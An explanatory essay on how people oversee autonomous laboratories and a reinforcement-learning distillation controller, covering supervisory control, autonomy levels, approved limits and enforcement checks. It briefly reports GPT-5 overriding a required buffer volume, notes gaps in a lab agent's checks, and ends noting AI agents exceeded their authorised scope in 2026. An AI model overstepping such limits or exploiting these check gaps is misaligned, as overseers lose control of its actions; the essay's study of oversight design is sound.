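# Human oversight of autonomous laboratories and factories: from operating the process to reviewing it

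## What changes when people review a process instead of running it?

When a machine chooses and carries out the steps of a process, people oversee it by setting its goals and limits, watching it run, stepping in when something goes wrong, and approving or rejecting the output. Chemical plants and power stations have worked roughly this way for decades. Laboratories started later, but some have gone further by letting software choose the next experiment, which used to be the scientist's job. People are still responsible for the results in both settings, so it matters whether their oversight can change an outcome or only records who approved it.

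Comparing two ways of handling one chemical reaction, the Suzuki coupling, shows what people give up when they review a process instead of running it. The reaction joins two carbon-based fragments, one of them carrying boron, usually with a palladium catalyst. It is one of the five reactions medicinal chemists perform most, according to *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*. An industrial example, *Bayesian Optimization of a Suzuki Coupling*, lists six conditions to set: reaction time, temperature, the proportion of one starting material, the amount of catalyst, the amount of ligand (a molecule that binds the metal and changes how it behaves) and the volume of solvent.

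A chemist at the bench picks a value for each variable, runs the reaction, looks at the flask, measures the yield and changes something. *Emerging trends in the optimization of organic synthesis* describes this as the historical norm, with chemists guided by intuition and changing one variable at a time. This method is slow and can miss values that work only in combination, but the chemist knows why each run followed the last.

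Another chemist hands the search to a machine. In *Data-science driven autonomous process optimization*, a robot and a machine-learning algorithm optimised a Suzuki coupling without human intervention, aiming for more of one geometric form of the product and less of the other. The system varied the ligand, the proportions of the ingredients and the temperature. Over 161 experiments the yield of the wanted form rose from 30% to 73%, as *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* recounts (the caption of its own figure gives 70%). A chemist who supervises such a campaign, meaning a series of experiments run towards one objective under one authorisation, approves the objective, the permitted ligands, the ranges and the budget, and later reads the results. Several things have dropped out of that chemist's day:

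- choosing which conditions to try next, and when a disappointing ligand has had enough chances;
- deciding whether an odd result deserves a repeat before later experiments build on it;
- turning the instrument's raw signal into a yield, which software now does;
- seeing the flask, with its undissolved solid or unexpected colour, unless a camera or sensor happens to record it.

The last two are easy to underrate. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a trial in which a software agent searching for the best oxidant for a reaction ordered the measurements, interpreted them and flagged the samples that had failed to transfer. Anyone who read only the final ranking depended on those flags. The researchers did reproduce the ranking with a separate analysis of the instrument's peaks, but somebody had to decide to do that. The final result can also be very short. The optimum for one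 of the couplings in *Suzuki–Miyaura cross-coupling optimization enabled by automated feedback* fits on one line: ten minutes at 110 °C with 1.2% of a particular catalyst, for an 82% yield.

The decisions left to the supervising chemist can still strongly affect the result. In the industrial example, the chemists began with 16 experiments chosen to represent 64 possible combinations. Those runs showed that reaction time and solvent volume mattered most, so the chemists widened both ranges before the algorithm took over. Had they kept the old ranges, the algorithm could not have found an optimum outside them.

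### Supervisory control

Engineers had a name for the supervising chemist's role long before laboratories adopted it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defines supervisory control as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took the term from the way a manager gives staff general directions and receives summaries from them. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also closes the control loop by sensing, deciding and acting on new information with "only blanket authorization and adjustment from the supervisor".

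Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five functions. Planning means deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop. Instructing means programming the plan into the computer. Monitoring means watching the automatic operation and making small corrections, for instance to a target temperature. Intervening means interrupting the automatic operation to start a different task or deal with an emergency. Learning means using the experience to plan better. Monitoring happens continually, interventions lead to new instructions less often, and learning feeds back into planning least often.

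In *Automation*, Sheridan adds a sixth function, diagnosing problems, between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful because diagnosis requires knowing how the process reached its present state, and a person who has left the steps to a machine may no longer know this. This difficulty is central to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

The chemist at the bench has operational control, which means that a person chooses or carries out the individual steps. The other chemist has supervisory oversight, which means that a person sets goals and limits, monitors, intervenes and reviews, while a machine chooses and carries out the steps. Supervisory oversight includes two jobs that people often treat as one. A supervisor watches a running process and can stop it or take over, while a reviewer approves or rejects a plan, a result or a record. A reviewer who never watches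 the process live works almost entirely on planning and learning, the slow functions at either end of Sheridan's scheme, and has little part in the functions between them.

### Three arrangements under one name

"Human oversight" can mean quite different things. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) gives the customary labels: human in the loop, human on the loop, and human in command. Writers use these labels differently, so they are not much help. Many people take "in the loop" to mean that a person approves each action, but Le Houx (2026), in *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments*, applies it to an operator who lets the system manage a whole campaign and keeps a veto over significant deviations. It is more informative to ask whether the machine waits for the person and what the person has to look at.

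When a person must approve every action, the machine proposes each step and waits. The person has no fixed deadline, but the number of requests limits how long they can practically spend on each one. At five minutes each, approving the 161 experiments of the Suzuki campaign would take more than thirteen hours, and the robot would be idle throughout. The person sees the proposed conditions and the earlier results, but not the outcome of the step they are approving.

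Live watching with the power to stop is different because the speed of the process limits how long a person has to act. A Suzuki reaction that runs for four to ten minutes leaves time to notice a fault and halt it. Le Houx describes a much faster case, an X-ray instrument that must follow a crack spreading at one micrometre per second and resolve details of 0.1 micrometres. The scene changes every 100 milliseconds, so with a tenfold safety margin the system must measure, compute and respond within 10 milliseconds. A person can still abort that experiment but cannot steer it. The information is current, but there is too much of it. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once.

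People reviewing a plan or a record can take hours or days. Someone who reviews a plan sees only what is intended, but can reject it before anything happens. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, for example, nothing runs until a researcher has approved the campaign and enabled it. The agent then selects measurements within the approved limits. It cannot change those limits or reach the instrument directly, and laboratory software checks and logs every request. Someone who reviews a record has the most information, if the system logged it, but gets it too late to save the material. Rejecting the record can keep a bad batch off the market but cannot undo a spill. Slow review is useful mainly when a process is repeated. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) makes this point when it separates real-time oversight from a slower kind that uses data gathered over days or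 weeks and aims to prevent the next harm.

A laboratory can use all of these together, but it is misleading to use only the last and describe it in words that suggest the others.

### The laboratory cycle and its factory counterpart

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the next experiment and machines carry it out. Chemists call this work the design-make-test-analyse cycle, and biologists call it design, build, test and learn. In the Suzuki campaign, *design* is choosing the next ligand, proportions and temperature; *make* is running the reaction; *test* is measuring what formed; and *analyse* is converting that measurement into a yield and updating the model used to choose the next design. A laboratory where a person makes that choice is automated but not self-driving.

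*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) breaks the cycle down further and treats translating a chosen experiment into a protocol that machines can execute as a separate step. A language model's mistakes can be more serious here than in text, because an incorrect command to a laboratory can damage equipment, waste scarce material or create a hazard.

Factories have counterparts for most of this. A recipe sets out the materials, quantities, order of steps and target conditions for a product. A controller reads a sensor, compares the reading with a target value (the set point) and adjusts a valve or heater to reduce the difference. Supervisors watch many controllers from a control room and adjust the set points. The batch record documents how one batch was made, and a reviewer reads it before the product leaves the site.

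A factory normally holds its recipe fixed and treats a departure as a warning, so its reviewer has a standard to compare the record with. A self-driving laboratory varies the recipe deliberately to find a better one, so its reviewer has the harder task of judging whether a surprising result is a discovery or a fault such as a blocked needle. The factory reviewer usually has more to lose, however, because production is on a much larger scale. Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, contrast screening experiments of 1 to 250 millilitres with production vessels of 50 to 200,000 litres. They expect fully autonomous cycles to become less applicable as volumes grow and safety, regulation and fluid dynamics impose tighter limits.

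### What autonomy levels leave out

Researchers commonly describe such systems by level. The idea comes from the scale that SAE International, an engineering standards body, devised for self-driving cars, which *Levels of autonomy in synthetic biology engineering* adapted for laboratories. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, give a version with five levels:

| Level | Name | What the machine does | What people still do |
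|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted operation | Defined tasks, such as dispensing liquids | Nearly everything else |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | At least one intellectual task, such as drafting a protocol | The rest of the cycle |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Repeated cycles, each informed by the last | Supply hypotheses, handle anomalies |
| 4 | High autonomy | The same, and revises its hypotheses as it goes | Provide initial hypotheses, goals and plans |
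| 5 | Full autonomy | The whole scientific method | Set high-level goals, restock and maintain, receive results |

Papers place the same or similar systems at different levels on these scales. Tobias and Wahab put A-Lab, a system at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that synthesises inorganic powders, at Level 4 and say nobody has reached Level 5. Le Houx puts A-Lab at Level 5. Tobias and Wahab rate a mobile robot chemist at Level 3, while *Cross-disciplinary perspectives on the potential for artificial intelligence across chemistry* gives a mobile robotic chemist as its example of the fourth level.

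Better definitions might clear up those disagreements, but a level would still measure the machine's share of the work and give almost no information about the person's situation. Two laboratories at Level 3 could have very different oversight. In one, a trained chemist might watch a live feed with the authority to halt the robot, while in the other a manager might receive a summary on Monday morning. Level 3 also makes people responsible for anomalies, yet *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) includes flagging anomalies among the system's tasks. People then learn of a problem only if the system recognises it.

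High autonomy levels do not remove the need for people either. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* that current designs often assume near-perfect automation, although robots become misaligned and software fails in real laboratories. They built a remote-control interface so that a person could retrieve a dropped vial or put back a missing holder. The success of such an intervention depends on the camera view, the controls and the operator's skill, which the autonomy level does not measure.

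### Four conditions for oversight that works

The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight effective when it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a stricter standard than having someone in the role. To meet that standard in a laboratory or plant, the person must be able to see what matters, understand it and act in time, and must have the authority and motive to act.

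The main philosophical source for conditions of this kind is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024). They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power over it, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control and fitting intentions. This is a definition, not an experimental finding, and they deliberately leave words such as "sufficient" open because different settings demand different amounts. The four practical conditions divide the same requirements differently, because a missing sensor, a confused reviewer and a late alarm need different repairs.

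Epistemic access consists mostly of seeing and understanding. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish the two, since they require that the relevant signs be available and that the person notice them and interpret them correctly. In earlier human-factors work, Sheridan and Hennessy wanted a system to give its supervisor all the information a particular decision needs and no more, in the most understandable form, with an alert when a condition needs attention. A chemist cannot see the raw signal from a suspect run unless the system provides it, and even then may not understand it well enough to tell a failed injection from a failed reaction.

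To act in time, a person needs an option that works. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a broken stop button, and note that an override available for only a split second may amount to no override at all. Self-control also matters, both for acting in time and for seeing what is happening. If watching is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the person fails at the job without having done anything unusual.

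Authority and motive are harder to observe from outside. Overseers may be able to halt a production line, but whether they do depends on what happens to them afterwards. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a person who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output through, and Gaube and colleagues point to productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. A lack of choice may also change how overseers see their own part. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. The finding concerns what people felt and does not establish that they would have supervised worse. Still, a reviewer who has learned that rejections get overruled might stop reading closely by the hundredth record.

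## How much control have laboratories and factories handed over?

The laboratories that have handed over the most control let software choose experiments, run them and interpret the results, though people still decide what the work is for and keep the equipment supplied. One well-documented chemical plant lets software set only two valves, but has done so for more than four years. Most of the available evidence comes from the organisations that built, use or sell the systems, which matters most for their accounts of how little their staff had to do.

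### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

The A-Lab in Berkeley, which researchers have rated at both Level 4 and Level 5, runs overnight with nobody in the room. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes robots that process powders, bake them, scan the product with X-rays and, in battery work, measure how well it conducts ions. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work halts. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so the system alerts a graduate student, who may well be asleep, by e-mail and Slack. The student can log in remotely, check the cameras and try to fix the problem.

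This student can intervene but has not been monitoring. They arrive after the stop and have to work out what happened in the previous hours from camera views and whatever the system logged. That may be good enough for a jammed rack, provided the halted equipment is in a safe state, meaning people can leave it without harm. Contaminated powder may go unnoticed, though, because it doesn't necessarily stop the robots or wake anyone.

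It is less clear who chooses the A-Lab's experiments. Sisson writes that each result feeds the next experiment, but also lists "deciding what to test next" among the jobs people do. People may choose the target material and let the agent choose how to make it, or they may approve a queue of experiments before going home, which would be a quite different form of oversight. People also have to verify the results. Outside researchers' questions led to a correction of the laboratory's 2023 paper on new materials.

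OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds automated biology laboratories, have published a much fuller record of who did what. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced the project in February. Cell-free synthesis makes protein in extracted cell contents instead of in living cells. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues set the goal of making a green fluorescent protein as cheaply as possible. The language model GPT-5 chose the ingredients and their amounts. Robots mixed them in plates of 384 small wells, incubated them and measured the glow, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch.

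Over six rounds in six months, the robots ran 480 plates containing 29,527 different mixtures, although the paper's counts for the separate rounds add up to 28,008. The whole project tested about 36,000. The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 a Stanford laboratory had reported.

Smith and colleagues describe human intervention as "primarily limited" to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. That may be a fair description of the work on a typical plate, but it leaves out a good deal of what people did before the project and between rounds. They also:

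- wrote every protocol the robots followed, and the software checks on each design's layout, replicates and permitted volumes;
- reformulated several reagents during the first round, after GPT-5's notes had pointed out that supposedly identical samples varied by more than 40%;
- bought the additional reagents GPT-5 had suggested, where a supplier sold them, and added them to its list;
- changed the DNA template and the preparation of the cell extract after the third round;
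- gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software and the preprint describing the Stanford benchmark, all from the fourth round.

Cost and yield improved sharply in that fourth round. Smith and colleagues credit the changes jointly for the improvement, so the experiment cannot show how much of it came from GPT-5's choices. The $422 figure also comes from follow-up tests, which staff ran by hand in 2-millilitre tubes on the fourth round's leading mixtures. In the 384-well plates used for the main search, the winning mixture made only 0.29 grams of protein per litre, compared with 3.04 in the tubes, probably because less oxygen reached it.

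No person had to approve each design. The team generated about twice as many as it needed, discarded those that failed the software checks and selected among the rest. In the first three rounds, another language model, instructed to act as a principal investigator, scored the designs. The next two rounds used no scoring, and the last used a rubric that human experts had written. In the early rounds, both high-scoring and low-scoring designs produced good mixtures, so it is unclear whether the model's scoring helped.

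Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws, which the team reports finding only after running the plates. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the volume of a required buffer to make room for other reagents, which pushed the reactions over their volume limit. In the other, it made a mistake converting nanolitres to microlitres, so it added only glucose and ribose to each well. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* may describe the first of these plates from the laboratory's side. GPT-5 had specified a negative amount of water, and Ginkgo's technicians saw the problem and ran the experiment anyway at a slightly larger volume. If this was the same plate, the technicians were exercising judgement about a faulty design as well as loading and unloading.

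Everyone listed on the paper works for one of the two companies, and Ginkgo sells runs on its automated laboratory. NPR's *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (2026) noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. It also reported that two of Ginkgo's founders stress that people are still needed to supply the right questions and constraints. One of them, Reshma Shetty, now spends more time designing experiments because she no longer has to rush off to pipette.

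AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates some of the work that Ginkgo's staff kept. Its software agents decide which variables are worth changing and write the code that operates the instruments. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes six language-model agents. Four handle planning: they draft procedures, search the literature, check which reagents are available and suggest improvements. A fifth writes the instrument code, and the sixth runs the code, validates the results and reports back.

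One demonstration was a test for particular genetic sequences. The user asked for a reading every five minutes and set the fluorescence level above which a sample counted as positive, and the agents worked out the rest of the procedure. They added a step to close the tubes during incubation, which the user had not mentioned. They also noticed that their own code left out a transfer, an error that would have sent empty wells through the instruments. The automated test and a manual test identified the same samples as positive.

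A second demonstration gave the agents more discretion. The user wanted to build DNA strands with the highest yield in the least time, with yield as the priority. Over several rounds, the agents chose a washing buffer, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. These changes increased the yield of each step from 93% to about 98%. The agents then tried to shorten the reaction, but stopped when the yield dropped. In the industrial Suzuki example, by contrast, chemists set the ranges before the algorithm started.

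*AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (Nakamura, 2026), an article for a Japanese technology site, covers the version of the AutoDNA work published in *Nature* in November 2026. In the main demonstration, AutoDNA encoded digital data as DNA, made and stored the DNA, then read it back and recovered the data. The researchers report 11,382 instrument operations and no errors in the recovered data. People still restocked reagents and consumables and maintained the equipment.

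Error-free recovery is strong evidence that the execution worked, because the researchers knew exactly what the output should be. They would not know this in advance for a new scientific finding. AutoDNA also has the same agent run and validate an experiment, so an agent that misunderstood an instrument could repeat the mistake when checking its own work.

These laboratories are unusual. Helleckes and colleagues place most current automation in bioprocessing (making products with living cells or their components) at Levels 1 and 2, with significant human oversight. They give no count of laboratories, so this is an expert judgement. Some recent tools take on a narrower job. AutoLabs at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, for example, translates a scientist's goals into instructions for robots.

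Helleckes and colleagues attribute the slow progress to scale, safety, regulation and the uncertainty of biological experiments. Cost is another obstacle, because automating a rarely used procedure may never pay for itself. They expect most future laboratories to combine a few highly automated processes with others that people do partly or wholly by hand. Even the Ginkgo project worked this way, with robots running the plates and staff testing the best mixtures in tubes.

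### A distillation column that software controls

ENEOS Materials, formerly JSR's synthetic-rubber business, uses distillation to separate butadiene from other hydrocarbons at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Ordinary controllers already ran much of the process, but at one tower operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes how the company and its automation supplier, Yokogawa, gave that task to software using reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns from the results of repeated trials.

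The software first trained on a simulator that the team built from plant data. Engineers examined its behaviour and sent it back for more training if they could not explain its actions or see an energy benefit. For the next six months it only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the settings they accepted into the plant's control system. The software began moving the valves itself only after this period.

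The operators of this tower therefore moved from operational control to six months of approving individual actions, and then to supervisory oversight. They can still stop the software and return to conventional control. Yoshiro Sakura, the ENEOS manager who presented the project, said the AI "was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limit what it may do, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks remain active. An interlock is a device or program, separate from the controller, that blocks unsafe actions regardless of the controller's commands.

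From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the software ran the tower for 840 hours without a manual takeover or any product that missed its specification. Operators working at their old pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. Over the following year, the software handled seasonal temperature swings of about 40 °C and cut steam use by about 40% compared with manual control. Yokogawa (2023) announced the software's formal adoption in March 2023, and Sakura says it has been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model.

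More than one version of the software produced that long record. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that a model Yokogawa had improved using ENEOS's data took over in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown. People were therefore still evaluating and revising the controller, even though they no longer adjusted the valves.

The operating figures all come from the two companies. Sakura presented his figures at a Yokogawa customer conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. The claim of no takeovers is precise, but it covers only the first 35 days. For the years since, "no model-related problems" is less precise, because operators may have switched the software off for other reasons. An independent count of how often they switched it off, and why, would be much better evidence of how far the plant depends on its operators.

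Manufacturers sometimes call a plant a "lights-out factory" if it runs with nobody on the production floor. The term describes where people are, but it is easy to mistake for a description of who makes the decisions. Machines in an empty factory may only repeat a fixed program, while the ENEOS software makes decisions all day in a plant that still has operators. The A-Lab runs with nobody present after midnight, but only until a rack jams. To judge a company's lights-out claim, an outsider would need to know how many people work on each shift, including those who watch remotely, and how often they have to step in.

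### Recognising that something is wrong

At ENEOS, the tower had a target level and the product had a specification, so a departure from either was a reason to act even before anyone knew the cause. Helleckes and colleagues recommend that hybrid laboratories, particularly in regulated production, have a similar safeguard that makes the system wait for a person whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range.

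This rule is difficult to apply in a laboratory that varies its recipes on purpose. The Ginkgo plate with the conversion error produced no protein, but some correctly prepared mixtures, including those with very high phosphate, also produced almost none. A zero in one well could have come from a poor recipe or a mistake in preparing it. A whole plate of zeros was much less likely to come from poor recipes alone. If the error had changed each quantity by only 20%, the wells might have glowed a little less and GPT-5 might have drawn the wrong conclusion about the ingredients.

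Laboratories can reduce the difficulty by including samples whose correct readings they already know. Ginkgo reserved three columns of each plate for known amounts of the protein, and the robots took a reading before incubation to confirm that these standards were present. If a standard gives the wrong reading, the staff know to suspect the equipment or the measurement, regardless of the results from the new mixtures. This makes an abnormal measurement easier to define than an abnormal discovery. However, the standards could not have exposed the conversion error, because their wells received none of the reagents GPT-5 had specified.

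The information the software receives also matters. GPT-5 received mainly protein yields for the first three rounds, and began receiving records of liquid-handling errors and actual incubation times only in the fourth. Incubation was supposed to last 20 hours but sometimes took up to 30 when the laboratory was busy, so before the fourth round GPT-5 could have mistaken the effect of a delay for that of an ingredient. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, points out that a failure nobody measures goes unnoticed, however autonomous the platform. Factories have this problem too, but staff who repeat one process for years have more chances to discover what they forgot to measure.

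The same difference limits how far laboratories can copy ENEOS's gradual handover. The operators learned something useful from six months of checking recommendations because the tower would keep doing the same job afterwards. A laboratory could test its pipetting or sample transport this way. It would have more difficulty gathering comparable evidence about the software's choice of experiments, since the scientific question may have changed by the time the trial ends.

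### Who decides what

In the table, "release" means letting a result or product go out for other people to rely on.

| Decision | A-Lab | OpenAI and Ginkgo | AutoDNA | ENEOS column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | People set the direction of research | People: cheapest protein per gram | The user, in ordinary language | People: steady level, heat recovery and product quality |
| Limits | People, who design and refine the process | People: reagent list, volumes and software checks | The user's requirements and the available reagents, which an agent checks | People: fixed rules, alarms and interlocks |
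| Next step | An agent proposes it; people's part in the choice is unclear | GPT-5 designs the mixtures; scoring or random selection picks which to run | Agents, including when to stop | Software, for two valves only |
| Execution | Robots | Robots, using protocols people wrote; people load materials | Robots and instruments, using code an agent wrote; people restock | Software, through the plant's control system |
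| Fault recovery | Robots where they can; otherwise a graduate student, often remotely | People revise reagents and software checks | Agents correct code and work around busy instruments; people maintain equipment | Operators can stop the software and take over; interlocks act independently |
| Interpretation | An agent first; people verify | GPT-5; people check its conclusions and retest leading mixtures | Agents, using any threshold the user set | Software reads the process; engineers assess its performance |
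| Release | People publish the findings | People publish the results and sell the improved mixture | An agent reports test results to the user; people publish the research | Outside the software's task |

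## How can people set limits and let the system act within them?

A chemist who doesn't want to approve every experiment can instead approve limits on the methods, materials, quantities and budget a system may use without further approval. That one decision replaces dozens of later ones. For this to work, the limits have to exclude the actions the chemist would have refused, and something has to enforce them while nobody is watching.

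*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* documents such an arrangement in unusual detail. A University of Toronto group was searching for the best oxidant for a reaction that joins two molecules of p-toluidine to make a dye. The plate's 28 wells held six oxidant systems at four strengths each, plus four controls. The agent proposed this layout, chemists reviewed it, and people pipetted the mixtures by hand. Only after that did the agent have authority to choose which wells to measure, and in what order, on an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components by mass.

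The researcher described what the campaign needed, and the agent drafted the limits: the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and the maximum number of injections. The researcher approved them once, on a single screen. Because the agent had written the draft, this approval was the main chance for a person to notice a limit that was too loose. The researcher could turn off the separate "agent execution" switch at any time.

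### One request on its way to the instrument

Suppose the agent decides to measure well E4. Its request first goes to checking software that runs in the agent's own process on the laboratory server. This software confirms that the request is complete, the emergency stop is off and agent execution is on. It also compares the well, method, volume and remaining budget with the approved limits.

A database service then confirms that the sample exists and belongs to a project the researcher may use, and opens a record for the measurement. Another program, on the instrument's computer, reserves the instrument, compares the method with its own approved list and checks that the queue has room. The run joins the queue only if every check passes. Otherwise, the agent receives an error message giving the reason and can correct the request or wait. When a measurement finishes, a background program copies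 the data to the agent's workspace and starts the agent's next turn.

The checks only partly overlap. According to the researchers' list, the instrument's computer checks the method again, but only the software in the agent's process checks the budget and the permitted wells. A fault in that software could remove the cap on injections while the method check still worked normally.

### What the software refused

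During the campaign the agent made 465 tool calls, meaning requests to other software, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | What the refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was off | 1 | An injection before the researcher had enabled the agent |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | A second set of limits on the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Two sessions submitting runs at the same time |
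| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | An endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Spending budget twice on one well |
| The queue was full | 1 | Overrunning the instrument's 20-run queue |

The refusal of the early injection concerned authority, and the duplicate campaigns could have made it unclear which limits applied. The other nine refusals concerned routine conflicts over shared equipment, and none involved a chemical hazard.

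None of the 12 refused requests was for a forbidden well, an unapproved method or an injection over budget. The agent stayed within those limits, so the campaign does not show whether the software would have stopped it from crossing them. The 12 refusals out of 465 calls are also not a useful failure rate, because most of the calls had nothing to do with starting a measurement. The agent submitted 31 injections, and ten of the refusals occurred while it was trying to submit wells.

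The longest period without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. All 12 refusals came in the campaign's first 52 minutes, so at least seven and a half hours of that period passed without a refusal. This is reasonable evidence that the routine could run without step-by-step approval, although the researcher may have been watching a dashboard without typing.

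### Where the arrangement was weak

About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went directly into the campaign record, bypassing the approval step. The agent had not exceeded its authority, and the researcher was entitled to ask for the change, but anyone able to edit the record could loosen a limit without a new approval. The campaign used exactly 20 injections, so the original limit would have been enough.

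The limit did not apply to another 11 injections, which the agent made as single measurements before the researcher approved the campaign. The switch that enables the agent also lets it submit single measurements outside a campaign.

Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop control. By design, the emergency stop blocks new submissions but lets a running injection finish. This hardly matters for a seven-minute measurement, but it would matter for an overheating reaction. The researchers also had not tested whether a worrying result could pause the campaign until a person decided what to do.

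The checks controlled which requests reached the instrument but did not assess chemical danger. The agent could only measure mixtures that people had already prepared, in volumes of 0.2 millilitres. The researchers now hope to let the agent choose which mixture to prepare next. This would make the lack of a hazard check much more serious, and they suggest adding a separate chemical-safety agent before a person approves the limits.

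Measuring every well also meant that the physical campaign could not test the agent's ability to choose among them. The researchers tested this separately by replacing the instrument with a simulator that returned the stored result for whichever well the agent picked. They ran 23 simulated campaigns with budgets of 1 to 28 injections. With one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two of three campaigns, and with eight or more, it succeeded in all 14. A random choice of eight wells would include the best one 29% of the time.

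The researchers did at most three runs at each budget, and all the runs used the same plate and the same language model. They did not compare the agent with the optimisation algorithms that chemists already use.

The test suggested that a limit can affect how an agent searches. The agent typically reached the best well around its seventh injection, but when its budget was 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one on the 21st. Only one campaign had that budget, so this could be chance. If the pattern holds, the person approving a large budget should specify whether they want to find the best well quickly or get data on every well.

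### Limits on a process that keeps changing

The Toronto limits are mostly lists and counts. A heated reactor also needs limits on quantities that change continuously, and *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for self-driving laboratories, sets out a way to define and enforce them. It borrows the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where the term means the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. For a laboratory, the domain becomes a set of inequalities that must all hold at once. The chemical examples include:

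- a reactor temperature below the maximum its materials can withstand;
- a vessel pressure no higher than 80% of the rated bursting pressure;
- solvent vapour below the permissible exposure limit;
- a cap on the total energy stored in the facility's chemicals.

Checking the present temperature is not enough, because a reactor may be below its maximum but heating too fast to stop in time. *Safe-SDL* therefore uses control barrier functions, a method from control theory that also restricts how quickly a process may approach a boundary. For temperature, the barrier function is the remaining margin, h = Tmax − T, and the controller must satisfy

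dT/dt ≤ γ(Tmax − T)

where γ is a constant that engineers choose. Suppose the maximum is 100 °C and γ is 0.1 per minute. At 60 °C the reactor may warm by up to 4 °C a minute, at 90 °C by 1 °C a minute, and at 100 °C not at all. If the agent requests more heating than this, a program calculates the closest command that satisfies the inequality and sends that one instead. An acceptable command passes through unchanged.

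A process that starts within the boundary will then stay within it, provided the model of the process is accurate, the readings are correct and frequent enough, and the equipment can do what the calculation requires. In chemistry, the last condition can be hard to meet. If a reaction can produce heat faster than the cooling system can remove it, it's possible that no available command satisfies the inequality, in which case the guarantee doesn't apply to that reactor.

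The software handles discrete actions, such as adding a reagent, differently. It records the request, reserves the equipment, simulates the action and tests the whole simulated path against the limits. If the action passes, it carries the action out and confirms the result. In the main example, an agent proposes adding all of a catalyst at once. The simulation predicts that the temperature would reach 300 °C, so the software rejects the command, and the agent then proposes adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes.

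*Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but gives no date and no measured temperatures. It reports no test of the complete framework and leaves deployment results to later versions. The mathematical guarantee comes from earlier control theory. The benchmarks it cites show that language models often miss laboratory hazards, which is a good reason to want independent limits but isn't evidence that the proposed limits work.

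*Safe-SDL* also cites *UniLabOS* (2025), an operating system for automated laboratories, as a practical implementation, but the two match less closely than their shared abbreviation, CRUTD, suggests. In *Safe-SDL* it refers to the simulate-and-test procedure, whereas in *UniLabOS* it stands for Create, Read, Update, Transfer and Delete, a set of operations that keeps digital records in step with physical materials. *UniLabOS* can simulate commands in advance to detect collisions and impossible movements, which supports the idea of simulating first but is little evidence about controlling a hot reactor.

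*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026), by several of the same researchers, still describes the run-time checks as proposed and lists the hardware safety tests as pending. The design blocks action when a sensor reading is missing or out of date, so a failed sensor is not mistaken for a normal temperature. The paper also describes testing such a system by deliberately introducing faults, counting how many hazardous actions the software intercepts and how many harmless ones it blocks, and measuring how long the process takes to reach a safe state. Such tests matter because a record without accidents is weak evidence of safety if nothing ever challenged the limits. The Toronto group could use the same approach by submitting requests for forbidden wells and excess injections.

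### Putting the limit outside the agent

AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so something outside the agent must enforce its limits. Instructions may influence an agent's choices, but they cannot physically prevent it from exceeding those limits.

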